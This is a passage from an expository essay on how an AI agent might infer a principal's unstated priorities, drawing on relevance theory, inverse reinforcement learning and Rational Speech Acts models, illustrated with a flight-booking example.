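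| The principal would get up early to save money, and would like some time to spare on arrival | Further conclusions that add to the relevance of the request (weak implicatures) |

This inference depends largely on processing effort. The mention of a meeting takes extra effort to process, and it is worth that effort only because it narrows the choice of flight.

The agent can then stop. It hasn't considered the aisle seat or the passport, but that isn't a mistake in interpretation, because nothing in the request depends on them.

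Grice's maxims don't settle how early the principal should arrive for the meeting. Relevance theory does better, because the agent can treat arriving by the start as strongly implicated and any extra time before it as weakly implicated. But this answer depends on the order in which the agent thinks of the possibilities. An assistant whose principal has travelled the night before every meeting for ten years would probably think of that first, and might not consider anything else.

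The difference between strong and weak implicatures also affects who is to blame for a bad booking. If the agent pays €40 more for a flight that arrives on time, the principal can hardly complain that the request said "cheapest", because the principal is responsible for conveying that the flight must be on time. But if the agent infers that someone who asks for the cheapest flight would accept a night on an airport bench, it shares the responsibility if the principal objects. The word "cheapest" encourages such inferences, but the agent chose this one. Strength is a matter of degree, so no fixed point separates what the principal conveyed from what the agent contributed. Wilson and Sperber note that technical instructions typically convey a few strong implicatures. An everyday request to an agent may rely much more on weak ones.

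Sperber and Wilson also describe what speaker and hearer share, which bears on the priorities the agent never reached. An assumption is *manifest* to someone who can represent it and accept it as true or probably true, even if they have never thought of it. When a doorbell rings, it is strongly manifest that somebody is at the door. It is less strongly manifest that the visitor is tall enough to reach the bell, and less still that nobody has stolen the bell. An assumption is *mutually manifest* to two people when it is manifest to both and it is also manifest to them that they share it. Sperber and Wilson prefer this to the older idea of mutual knowledge because it only requires that people be able to work out what they share.

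It is probably mutually manifest to a principal and a human assistant that passport scans shouldn't go to obscure websites, even if neither has ever thought about it. Relevance theory therefore has a place for background priorities, but they aren't part of what the principal communicated. To communicate an assumption, a speaker must intend to make it more manifest, and a request for a cheap flight has nothing to do with passports. Less may be mutually manifest with an AI agent, since principals often don't know which calendars and messages it can read.

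The extension to AI has two further weak points. Sperber and Wilson derive the presumption of relevance from the fact that hearers have limited attention and are selective about what they give it to. A program processes whatever its principal types, so the principal has less reason to make every word worth reading, and some people paste in whole email threads. The path of least effort may also be different for a machine. A speaker can roughly predict what will occur first to another person, but may have little idea what will occur first to an agent that can search ten years of correspondence in a second.

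### Telling strangers the time

Van der Henst and Sperber accept that relevance theory is too general to test directly, so researchers have to combine it with more specific assumptions and test what follows. Few of the resulting experiments involve anything like an unstated priority. The closest ones concern a very small request, "Do you have the time?"

People asked for the time often round it, answering "3:10" when their watch shows 3:08. To an asker with an appointment at 3:30 the two answers have the same practical consequences, and the round one is easier to take in. Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, tested whether speakers round for the hearer's benefit by approaching strangers in public places in Paris and Lille. The experimenters did not look at the strangers' watches to see how far each answer was from the displayed time.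 They relied on the fact that, if nobody rounded, 20% of answers would fall on a multiple of five minutes by chance, and estimated the percentage of people who round as

(percentage of answers on a multiple of five − 20) / 80

If 60% of answers fall on a multiple of five, for instance, then half the people are rounding.

| Where | Who answered, or what they heard | Answers counted | Estimated share who round |
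|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance, Paris | People with analogue watches | 49 | 97% |
| | People with digital watches | 38 | 57% |
| Shopping centre, Lille | A plain request | 44 | 94% |
| | A request from someone setting a watch | 42 | 49% |
| Luxembourg Gardens, Paris | An appointment 16 to 30 minutes away | 40 | 97% |
| | An appointment 14 minutes away or less | 59 | 75% |

The first comparison tests whether people round out of laziness. A round time is easier to read on an analogue watch, so rounding might only save the speaker trouble. On a digital watch, reading out the exact time is easier and rounding takes an extra step, yet more than half of the people with digital watches still rounded. People might also round because they don't trust their watches to the minute. The researchers tested this in Lille, where everyone had an analogue watch. The experimenter held up a watch and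 said it was going wrong. Rounding fell by almost half, so many people in the other group must have been confident enough to give an exact time but seen no need to.

In the Luxembourg Gardens, experimenters asked people for the time and added only that they had an appointment at a certain hour or half hour. An error of two minutes hardly matters when the appointment is 22 minutes away, but it may affect whether the asker hurries when the appointment is two minutes away. People gave more exact answers when the appointment was close, even though the experimenters never mentioned needing accuracy. The experimenters didn't know the prediction, so they are unlikely to have influenced the answers.

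Like an AI agent, these strangers received a request and a passing remark about its purpose, and some of them worked out from the remark how exact the answer had to be. But the effect was modest. Twelve of the 59 people in the later group gave a time that was not a multiple of five, compared with one of the 40 in the earlier group, and an estimated three quarters of the later group still rounded.

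Van der Henst and colleagues were challenging the view that speakers aim above all at strict truth, and their results count against it. The results count less clearly against Grice as a whole, because his maxim of Quantity would lead speakers to make the same adjustment. The experiments also measured how people chose an answer, not whether hearers interpret requests by following a path of least effort and stopping when an interpretation is relevant enough.

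Gibbs and Bryant (2008), in *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions*, followed this up with four experiments on how people answer questions about the time in real life. They again linked rounding to what is optimally relevant for the listener, and also examined the words around the number, the hesitations and how long people took to reply. They argue that an "um", a pause or a word such as "almost" helps the listener draw the right conclusions with less effort, for example that a rounded answer is good enough. Hesitations are more ambiguous evidence than rounding on a digital watch, since people also say "um" when they have trouble reading the dial.

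### How the speaker's beliefs enter

According to clause (b), the hearer's expectations depend on what the speaker knows and wants. The philosopher Marco Mazzone objected in 2009 and 2013 that relevance theorists never explain how this knowledge enters the process. Mazzarella sets out the objection and tries to answer it in *'Optimal relevance' as a pragmatic criterion* (2013).

In Mazzarella's example, a lecturer named Robyn has a son and a colleague who are both named Neil. A student tells her, "Neil has broken his leg." Robyn worries constantly about her son, so she thinks of him first, and the news would certainly be relevant enough for her to stop at that interpretation. But the student doesn't know she has a son, so the student can't have meant him. Clause (b) therefore excludes this interpretation, and Robyn considers the colleague next.

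An agent can face the same problem. Suppose a colleague of the principal added a board meeting in Lisbon to the shared calendar an hour ago. The principal hasn't seen it and is referring to a client meeting on the same day. The agent may well find the newest entry first. To reject it, the agent has to track what the principal knows as well as what is on the calendar.

Mazzone complained that the theory treats the speaker's beliefs as a filter, applied after the hearer has already formed an interpretation. Mazzarella replies that it needn't, because if those beliefs are already prominent in the hearer's mind, they help determine which interpretation takes the least effort, and the right one may come first. Mazzarella cites some evidence for this early influence. In a study by Breheny, Ferguson and Katsos (2013), hearers were less inclined to take "some" to imply "not all" when they assumed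 that the speaker didn't know whether "all" was true.

Mazzone also objected that the theory describes what the filter must achieve without identifying any mental mechanism that could do it. Mazzarella agrees that this needs an answer and proposes *epistemic vigilance*, a set of mechanisms that Sperber and colleagues introduced in 2010 to explain how people guard against misinformation. These mechanisms check whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether the content is believable. Mazzarella suggests that they also guard against misinterpretation. When Robyn thinks of her son, they lead her to check what the student knows about him. Because the student knows nothing about him, she moves on to the next candidate.

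This reply names the missing part and gives it a plausible origin, but Mazzarella calls the reply tentative. It covers a speaker's knowledge better than a speaker's preferences, such as a liking for formal titles. Mazzarella can only speculate about further mechanisms for handling preferences. Vigilance also takes effort, which hearers may not always be able or willing to make. Someone building an agent can learn from the exchange what the system has to check, but not how to check it.

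### Stopping too soon

A hearer who stops at the first satisfactory interpretation may miss something important that takes longer to find. This happens in the *selection task*, a psychology experiment. Participants see four cards marked 6, 4, E and A, and are given the rule that any card with a 6 on its front must have an E on its back. They choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The right choice is the 6 and the A, because an A with a 6 on its other side would break the rule. Most people choose the 6 alone, or the 6 and the E.

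Sperber, Cara and Girotto argued in 1995 that people draw implications from the rule in order of ease and stop when it seems relevant enough. People can easily see that a 6 should come with an E, but it takes more work to see that no 6 should come with an A, and this second implication is usually not interesting. In the researchers' most successful attempt to make it interesting, a machine had been wrongly printing cards with a 6 and an A, and an engineer who had just repaired it stated the rule. The rule then implied that there would be no more such misprints, and a majority chose correctly. Wilson and Sperber point out that changing the effort and the effects changed how far people went in drawing implications.

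The experiment supports the procedure but also shows its danger. An agent that has worked out the arrival time has a satisfactory interpretation of the Lisbon request long before it considers what a reseller might do with a passport scan. A defender of the theory can reply that the procedure is for finding out what a speaker meant, and that a principal who meant the agent to think about passports should have made that easier to infer. The agent can also keep thinking after it has interpreted the request. When the reseller's website requests the scan, the agent has a new input that a sensible assistant would find highly relevant.

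This is a fair defence of relevance theory as an account of communication, but it also means that the comprehension procedure covers only part of the agent's job. An agent that treats a satisfactory interpretation as permission to act will miss some background priorities. Working out which further considerations matter, without examining all of them, is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem.

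### Can anyone measure relevance?

Wilson and Sperber accept that cognitive effects and processing effort have no agreed unit. Researchers can time a response or count the conclusions someone draws, but they can't measure how strong those conclusions are or how much attention it took to reach them. Wilson and Sperber reply that the mind doesn't need such measurements, since people can often tell which of two inputs is more relevant, much as they can compare two weights without scales. Experimenters can also hold effort constant while varying the effects, or the reverse, as they did with the cards.

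The reply works less well when effects and effort rise together. By reading 300 old emails, an agent might learn how many changes the principal will tolerate. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much effort the effect justifies, and a theory that only ranks simple cases doesn't settle that. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, proposed to explain relevance by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from a piece of evidence. Information gain can be calculated, but it measures only effect, not effort.

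Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, take a similar route and add a rough stand-in for effort. They don't try to measure relevance itself. Their program calculates how far an utterance shifts the hearer's probabilities on the questions the hearer cares about. For a statement with probability p before the utterance and q after it, the shift is

p × ln(p/q) − p + q

This is zero if nothing changes. The total over all the statements is a form of *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

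In their example, Peter offers Mary coffee at six in the evening, and Mary says she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Peter wants to know which of eight drinks Mary would refuse. The program contains facts about drinks, each with a probability, and rules linking "energizing drink" to properties such as keeping people awake. Before Mary speaks, Peter puts the probability that she doesn't want coffee at 0.40. Afterwards he puts it at 0.92. The probability that she would refuse cola, which nobody mentioned, rises from 0.50 to 0.92. Mary has strongly implicated that she doesn't want coffee and more weakly that she doesn't want cola, and the weaker implicatures could guide Peter's next offer.

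Unger and Buschmeier compare five interpretations, which differ in the background knowledge Peter uses and in what he wants to know.

| Background knowledge | What Peter wants to know | Total shift |
|---|---|---|
| The eight drinks | Which drinks Mary would refuse | 2.35 |
| Coffee only | The same | Infinite, because most questions get no answer |
| The eight drinks, and which of them are hot | The same | 0.74 |
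| The eight drinks, and facts about healthy living | The same | 2.35 |
| The eight drinks, and facts about healthy living | The same, and whether Mary is health-conscious | 2.42 |

Their rule first discards any interpretation that leaves Peter's questions unanswered. Of those that remain, it takes the one with the largest total shift. If two are tied, it keeps the one that uses fewer facts, on the assumption that more facts mean more effort. As long as Peter only wants to know about drinks, the rule selects the plain knowledge of eight drinks, the interpretation relevance theory favours. If he also cares about Mary's attitude to health, perhaps because he will be serving food later, the extra facts become worth the effort.

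The simulation shows that the theory can be implemented as a working program. It is not evidence that people interpret utterances this way, because Unger and Buschmeier tested no participants and set the probabilities themselves. They suggest using the model to generate predictions for later experiments.

Some of the numbers also fit the theory less well than the totals suggest. Coffee, the subject of Peter's question, accounts for only 8% of the winning total, while fruit tea accounts for 62%. Unger and Buschmeier treat the low score for the version with hot drinks as a sign of wasted effort, but the added facts also change the conclusions, since the probability that Mary would refuse fruit tea ends at 0.69 instead of 0.02. Because no shift can be negative, adding a question about health could never have lowered the total.

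The model covers only the hearer. Unlike Rational Speech Acts models, another family of probabilistic models of communication, it has no stage at which a listener takes words purely literally. Its main limitation for an AI agent is that a person has to write out the candidate interpretations, background facts and the hearer's questions in advance. Unger and Buschmeier defend this by following Sperber and Wilson, who hold that science can explain how people evaluate hypotheses but not how they come up with them. An agent booking the Lisbon flight could use such a program to decide whether the principal probably minds a second change of plane, but the program would not take passports into account unless someone had listed them.

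## Inverse reinforcement learning: reading priorities from behaviour

The principal communicated nothing about aisle seats or passport scans in the request, but their past conduct may be evidence about both. Even if the principal has never described or noticed their own habits, five years of bookings might show that they nearly always take an aisle seat, pay more to avoid a second change and buy only from airlines' own websites.

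There is good reason to trust behaviour over statements. Paying €15 for an aisle seat is stronger evidence of a preference than saying "I like the aisle". Behaviour can also reflect considerations that a person could never list in full. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the priorities people forget to mention are often the ones their surroundings already satisfy. A householder doesn't think to tell a cleaning robot to spare the vases, because they are all intact. Their condition reflects years of care, and a robot could infer from it that the householder wants them kept that way.

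### From choices to a reward function

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from this kind of evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward function and learns behaviour that scores well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 definition of the reverse problem: given measurements of someone's behaviour over time, determine the reward function that the person is optimising. The machine should help the person optimise this reward function without adopting it as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

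People make mistakes, so most versions of IRL assume that they are *noisily rational*. They choose better options more often, but not always:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of an option is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At zero, the person picks at random, and at high values, the person almost always picks the best option.

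Suppose an airline charges €15 for an aisle seat and otherwise assigns a middle one. The agent considers two hypotheses about its principal and sets β at 0.1 per euro.

| Hypothesis | Reward for paying | Reward for not paying | Probability of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aisle is worth €30 to the principal | 30 − 15 = 15 | 0 | 4.48 / (4.48 + 1) = 82% |
| The aisle is worth nothing to the principal | 0 − 15 = −15 | 0 | 0.22 / (0.22 + 1) = 18% |

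If 40% of business travellers value the aisle, Bayes' rule puts the probability that this principal does at 75% after one paid booking and 93% after two. These figures depend heavily on β, which the agent cannot observe. The first booking would raise the probability only to 44% if β were 0.01, but to 99.9% if β were 0.5.

Observing more bookings doesn't always reveal what the principal wants, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who always books the aisle may want to stretch a leg, get off quickly or avoid climbing over strangers. These explanations predict the same bookings until the airline offers a window seat with extra legroom. Some of the ambiguity is mathematical. Adding 100 to the reward of every option leaves the probability of each choice unchanged, and a reward function that gives every outcome zero makes any behaviour optimal. An agent needs a prior to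 choose among the remaining reward functions, or it needs to observe choices for which they predict different behaviour.

### What an untrodden carpet shows

IRL usually starts from a record of what someone did. Shah and colleagues observed that a place where people have lived is a partial record of what they did there. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of a robot that can reach its destination by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. The robot has never seen anyone cross the room, but it can infer from the carpet's condition that people have avoided walking there and that it should too.

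This evidence can be strong. Suppose people who don't care about the carpet have a 50% chance of walking on it on each trip, while people who do care always walk around it. After ten trips, the chance that the carpet is still clean is 1 in 1,024 if nobody cares and 100% if they do. A robot that initially assigned a 1% probability to people caring should now assign 91%. The inference works only because people had the opportunity and a reason to walk on the carpet, since a carpet in a locked room would stay clean whether or not anyone cared about it.

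Shah and colleagues apply this reasoning to a whole environment with their algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP). They assume that a noisily rational person, Alice, acted there for some number of steps before the robot arrived.

1. For a candidate reward function, the algorithm calculates how likely Alice would have been to take each possible sequence of actions.
2. It adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in the state the robot found. The total is the probability of that state, given the candidate.
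3. It adjusts the candidate to make that probability as high as possible, allowing for a prior over reward functions.
4. It adds the result to the reward function that Alice specified, with a weight that sets the balance between them.

In the main example, Alice sends the robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. If Alice had not cared about vases, many of the routes open to her would have broken it, so the unbroken vase suggests that she did care. (The same room has carpets, but nobody leaves footprints on them, so they reveal almost nothing.)

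The researchers tested RLSP in small grid worlds against three alternatives. The first robot followed only the specified reward. The second also penalised any change from the state it started in, which resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level. The third used a method by Krakovna and colleagues (2018) that penalised actions that made other states unreachable.

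| Task | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The same, with a toy train running nearby | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples, with no reward specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train supplied with batteries, as specified | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
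| Keep the train supplied, though Alice left this out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Spare a vase far from Alice's own route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train task shows the problem with penalising every change. The robot that did so broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, because Alice's preferences did not help explain it. In the apple task, the basket had been empty and now held two apples, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted more. In the battery task, RLSP was right, but partly for the wrong reason. One battery was gone and the train was running, which gave it little basis for telling whether Alice wanted a working train or disliked batteries, so it inferred both.

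RLSP failed to protect the distant vase. Alice's route went nowhere near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it, and its survival was poor evidence of her preferences. The robot walked straight through it. Oddly, RLSP did better when the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, because the algorithm then had to account for routes that would have passed the vase. In that case, the robot went round it.

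The algorithm also needs to be given the length of time Alice had been there. It learned little when that time was set too short, since one or two actions could serve almost any purpose. If the time was set too long, it still learned what to avoid but underestimated how much she wanted the apples, because someone who picks only two in 100 steps can't want them much.

These are small demonstrations, and the researchers call their assumptions unrealistic. The robot knew exactly how its world worked, and the researchers had supplied the relevant features by hand, including the number of broken vases. They also question whether a robot should carry out tasks it has only inferred, because it might start picking apples instead of doing what Alice asked. Still, RLSP comes closer than any other form of IRL to the problem of unstated priorities, since Alice gives an instruction and expects the robot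 to respect a preference she left out. For the Lisbon agent, the principal's files and accounts correspond to the room. A passport scan in an encrypted folder is like the unbroken vase, because it would probably not be there if the principal didn't care who saw it.

A grid world is small enough for a computer to add up every possible past. For larger tasks, *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) trains neural networks to work backwards from the observed state, predicting the last action, the state before it, and so on. The algorithm, Deep RLSP, then simulates forwards from the earlier state, using its current estimate of the reward function. If the vase is whole in the backward simulations but broken in the forward ones, the algorithm raises the reward for whole vases. It also learns its own features instead of using hand-made ones.

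Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies, including a running "cheetah". They took snapshots of the bodies moving under an expert program's control and used Deep RLSP to infer the program's goal.

| Task, with ten snapshots | Expert program | Deep RLSP | Copying the snapshots' average features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
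| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |

Deep RLSP also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from a single snapshot, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. The results are mixed, since a method that ignores the past did much better at running backwards. These tests also measured skills, and none included something to avoid, such as a vase. Deep RLSP matched the original algorithm's successes in the grid worlds, but only with hand-made features. So the evidence that this approach can find an omitted priority still comes from very small worlds.

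Lindner and colleagues identify two further problems. A messy room may belong to someone who wants it clean but has no time to tidy it. And several people usually share a room, so its condition may be a compromise that none of them would have chosen.

### Requests and objectives as choices

Jeon and colleagues noticed that researchers were applying the same formula to many types of evidence, and proposed a general form, *reward-rational implicit choice*. It requires the set of options from which the person chose and a *grounding*, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The probability that a person makes a choice is then proportional to exp(β × the expected reward of the corresponding robot behaviour).

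| What the person does | What they could have done instead | How the choice translates into behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Taken any other route | The route itself |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping there, as opposed to carrying on |
| Leaves a room in some state | Left it in another state | The past actions that lead to that state |
| Gives an instruction | Given another instruction | Any behaviour that fits the words |
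| Writes a reward function | Written another one | What the robot does with it in the training environment |

For instructions, this is equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts model of language. If each choice depends only on the principal's reward function, the general form also lets an agent multiply the choices' probabilities and draw a single conclusion from old bookings, a tidy folder and today's request. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the agent may be wrong about which options the principal had. If the principal's employer pays for only one airline, for example, ten years of flying with it don't show that the principal prefers it.

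The last row of the table comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a stated objective as evidence about the true one. It assumes that a designer tends to write a reward function that works well in the situations they have in mind. In its example, a designer trains a robot on maps of dirt and grass, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which the designer forgot about. Taken literally, the reward function gives the robot no reason to avoid it. But a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training maps, so the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is safe.

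The robot therefore considers many possible reward functions and needs to plan for the worst of them, because planning for the average would ignore the uncertainty. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way generally avoided the lava, both when they could recognise it as a separate type of terrain and when they had only raw sensor readings. They did worse when the designer's reward function relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. These labels are not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings, which made it harder to work out what other reward functions the designer might have meant. The method is also overcautious, and would steer a robot away from something unexpected even if it were valuable. No human designers took part, so the simulations don't show whether people choose objectives in the way the model assumes.

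The principal who asked for the "cheapest" flight probably had ordinary airlines in mind. With those airlines, an agent can harmlessly ignore how passport scans are handled, so the request is no evidence that the principal doesn't care about it. When the search turns up an obscure reseller that demands a scan, the agent faces a case the principal probably didn't consider, as the simulated robot did when it encountered lava. This reasoning lets an agent infer a background priority without any record of past behaviour. But the agent has to guess which flights its principal was imagining, whereas the simulated robot knew which maps its designer had used.

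### When the person is teaching

Standard IRL treats the person as acting alone while a machine observes, but a person who knows that the machine is learning may behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) describe this situation as an *assistance game*, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the machine both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine does better if it learns the function, so the person may do better by teaching it to the machine.

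In their example, a person makes two items, either paperclips or staples, while a robot watches, and the robot then makes many more. The person can make two of one kind or one of each, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot would conclude from this that the person prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the reward is only 1.00, but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's output. Expert behaviour is therefore not always the best demonstration, and designers should expect experienced users to depart from it.

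Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, developed a solution in which the person and the robot take account of each other. The person acts *pedagogically*, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot interprets those actions *pragmatically*, as the choices of someone who is trying to be understood. In one scenario, the robot expects to help with a salad, but the person wants soup. The person waits instead of adding spinach. Someone who wanted salad would have added it, so the robot infers that the person wants soup. With standard IRL, the person also waits, but the robot fails to understand.

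The researchers then simulated a kitchen with four possible recipes and measured how often the pair cooked the right one.

| How reliably the simulated person chooses | Standard IRL | Teaching and interpreting |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The simulated people behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted, but real people may not. There can also be more than one solution. If a robot has a red and a blue button, pressing red could mean "fetch the red object" or "fetch the blue one", and either convention works as long as the person and the robot both use it.

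*One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, makes the stronger claim that standard IRL, by treating the person as acting alone, puts a hard limit on what the robot can infer, however rational the person is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a proof and an example. In the example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. One possible shape, an L, needs one block on top and one at the side, while the other needs both at the side. The person places a block at the side.

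Someone who wants the other shape would certainly do this, and someone who wants the L would do it half the time, since either move is as good. If b is the robot's prior probability that the person wants the other shape, the posterior is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With a prior of 25%, this gives only 40%, so the robot completes the L. Placing the block on top would also have led to an L. Whenever b is below one third, the person cannot stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

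The person can remove this limit by teaching the robot. Someone who wants the L and is thinking about what the robot will infer will put the block on top, because that can't suggest the other shape. The robot can then be certain that a block at the side means the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to reach an optimal solution if every goal has actions unique to it and signalling the goal has no downside for the person.

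The "hard bound" applies only to a single action. If the person faced the same choice repeatedly, each block at the side would double the odds in favour of the other shape. Repetition would be useless only if exactly the same actions were optimal for both goals. The proposed solution depends on people noticing very small advantages. Either move will usually produce an L, so the person prefers the top only because the robot might slip. The more reliable the person expects the robot to be, the smaller this advantage becomes, and a real person might overlook it. The researchers tested the method by calculation, without human participants.

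Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used human data and argued against assuming that people teach. In their example, a robot sees someone take the pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the robot assumes the person is just walking, and starts with even odds, it should conclude that there is a two-thirds chance the grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is teaching, it will be almost certain, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that this was allowed. That near-certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking.

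Milli and Dragan prove that, under their assumptions, a robot that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher never does better than one that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person, and it can do worse. They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. The robot had to work out which colours were safe. Even with participants who were trying to teach, a robot that assumed no teaching was at least as accurate as one that assumed teaching. Only 70% of the participants who were trying to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone acting alone.

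Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This helps a person trying to correct a robot. It does not help with background priorities, because nobody sets out to teach a priority they have never thought about. An agent that assumes every old booking was meant to teach it something will draw lessons the principal never intended.

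### Where the inference goes wrong

All these methods depend on a model of how people's choices relate to what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude from a mathematical analysis that very mild errors in this model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of behaviour will be entirely free of error. For example, a principal who keeps forgetting to book until the night before will have a history of expensive tickets. An agent whose model allows for random slips but not habitual lateness could infer that the principal prefers high fares, and more late bookings would only make it more confident in that mistake.

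A second objection is that researchers usually decide in advance which features a reward function can contain. Language models may help by picking out the features that matter. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tried this with a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a person, a table and a laptop. The robot represents the scene as 19 numbers, such as the position of the laptop. GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which numbers matter. During training, the method randomly alters the other numbers and penalises the learned reward function if its output changes.

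In simulation, an earlier method that used the instruction without marking any numbers as irrelevant needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well. The language model wrongly marked some numbers that were needed, so performance suffered when the researchers deleted everything it had marked. The gentler penalty allowed the system to recover from these mistakes. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the gap between the chosen movements and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller with the new method than with the earlier one.

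The researchers also tried incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". GPT-5 compared each demonstration with the shortest path and proposed what the person might have meant. Its proposals included the right meaning 76.4% of the time, across six simple preferences. This is a small but direct case of recovering something unsaid by combining words with behaviour. The model picks out what is relevant, but the researchers did not examine cognitive effects or processing effort, so the study does not test relevance theory. The model chose from 19 numbers that people had selected beforehand, so the method narrows a list of features without adding to it.

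Finally, a principal who has never flown has no past bookings to learn from, and one whose preferences are still unformed may have bookings that mean very little. The agent can fall back on what other travellers do, but only as a prior. After a year of service, most of the bookings on file will be the agent's own. Unless it separates them from the ones the principal made, it will treat its own guesses as evidence of what the principal likes.

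## Following instructions by modelling the speaker

A new principal has no past bookings for an agent to study, but has typed at least one request and could have typed something else. Bayesian accounts of *pragmatics*, the study of how people mean more than they literally say, treat the choice of sentence as evidence of what the person wants, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats the choice of booking.

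How much an agent can learn from a word depends on why the speaker used it. If a company's travel form starts every request with "Book me the cheapest flight", employees send the word "cheapest" whether or not they care about the fare, so the agent learns nothing from it. The agent learns more if the principal typed "cheapest" into an empty box. Suppose 90% of people who care about price would type the word, and 30% of people who don't. If the agent started at 50%, the probability that this principal cares about price rises to 75%.

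A *communication prior* is the assumption, made before reading a word, that the speaker chose the words in order to be understood. An agent with this assumption that reads "cheapest" asks what the principal must want, given that choice of word, instead of just searching for the lowest fare. The idea appeals to people who work on AI alignment because it treats the instruction as evidence about an unwritten target, rather than as the target to optimise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that optimising a target is dangerous when the target is incomplete. Even a badly worded instruction can lead the agent to the right conclusion, as long as the agent has roughly the right idea of how people word things. Inverse reward design treats a reward function as evidence in this way, and an agent could in principle treat its own program code as a message from its designers.

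Grice, Sperber and Wilson also held that hearers ask why a speaker said something. The Bayesian version adds a list of what the speaker could have said instead, with a probability for each. This makes the reasoning easy to check, but the result depends entirely on the model of the speaker, so an agent with a bad model will confidently misread its principal.

### A listener inside a speaker inside a listener

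The best-known version is *Rational Speech Acts* (RSA), which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build it up in three layers. The *literal listener* knows what words mean but does not consider why anyone chose them. It rules out whatever the words don't fit:

L₀(meaning given words) ∝ P(meaning) × (1 if the words are true of it, 0 if not)

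The *speaker* has a meaning in mind and prefers words that would lead the literal listener to it, less the trouble of saying them:

S(words given meaning) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(meaning given words) − cost of the words])

The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

L₁(meaning given words) ∝ P(meaning) × S(words given meaning)

The number α measures the speaker's rationality, as β does in inverse reinforcement learning. A speaker with a high α nearly always picks the best words available.

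Suppose the agent has shown its principal three flights. Flight A is cheap and leaves in the morning, B is cheap and leaves in the evening, and C is expensive and leaves in the morning. The principal can answer "cheap", "expensive", "morning" or "evening". Each flight is equally likely to be the one the principal wants, the four words are equally easy to say, and α is 1.

| Word | Literal listener | Speaker who wants A | Speaker who wants B | Speaker who wants C |
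|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap" | A 0.5, B 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| "dear" | C 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "morning" | A 0.5, C 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "evening" | B 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

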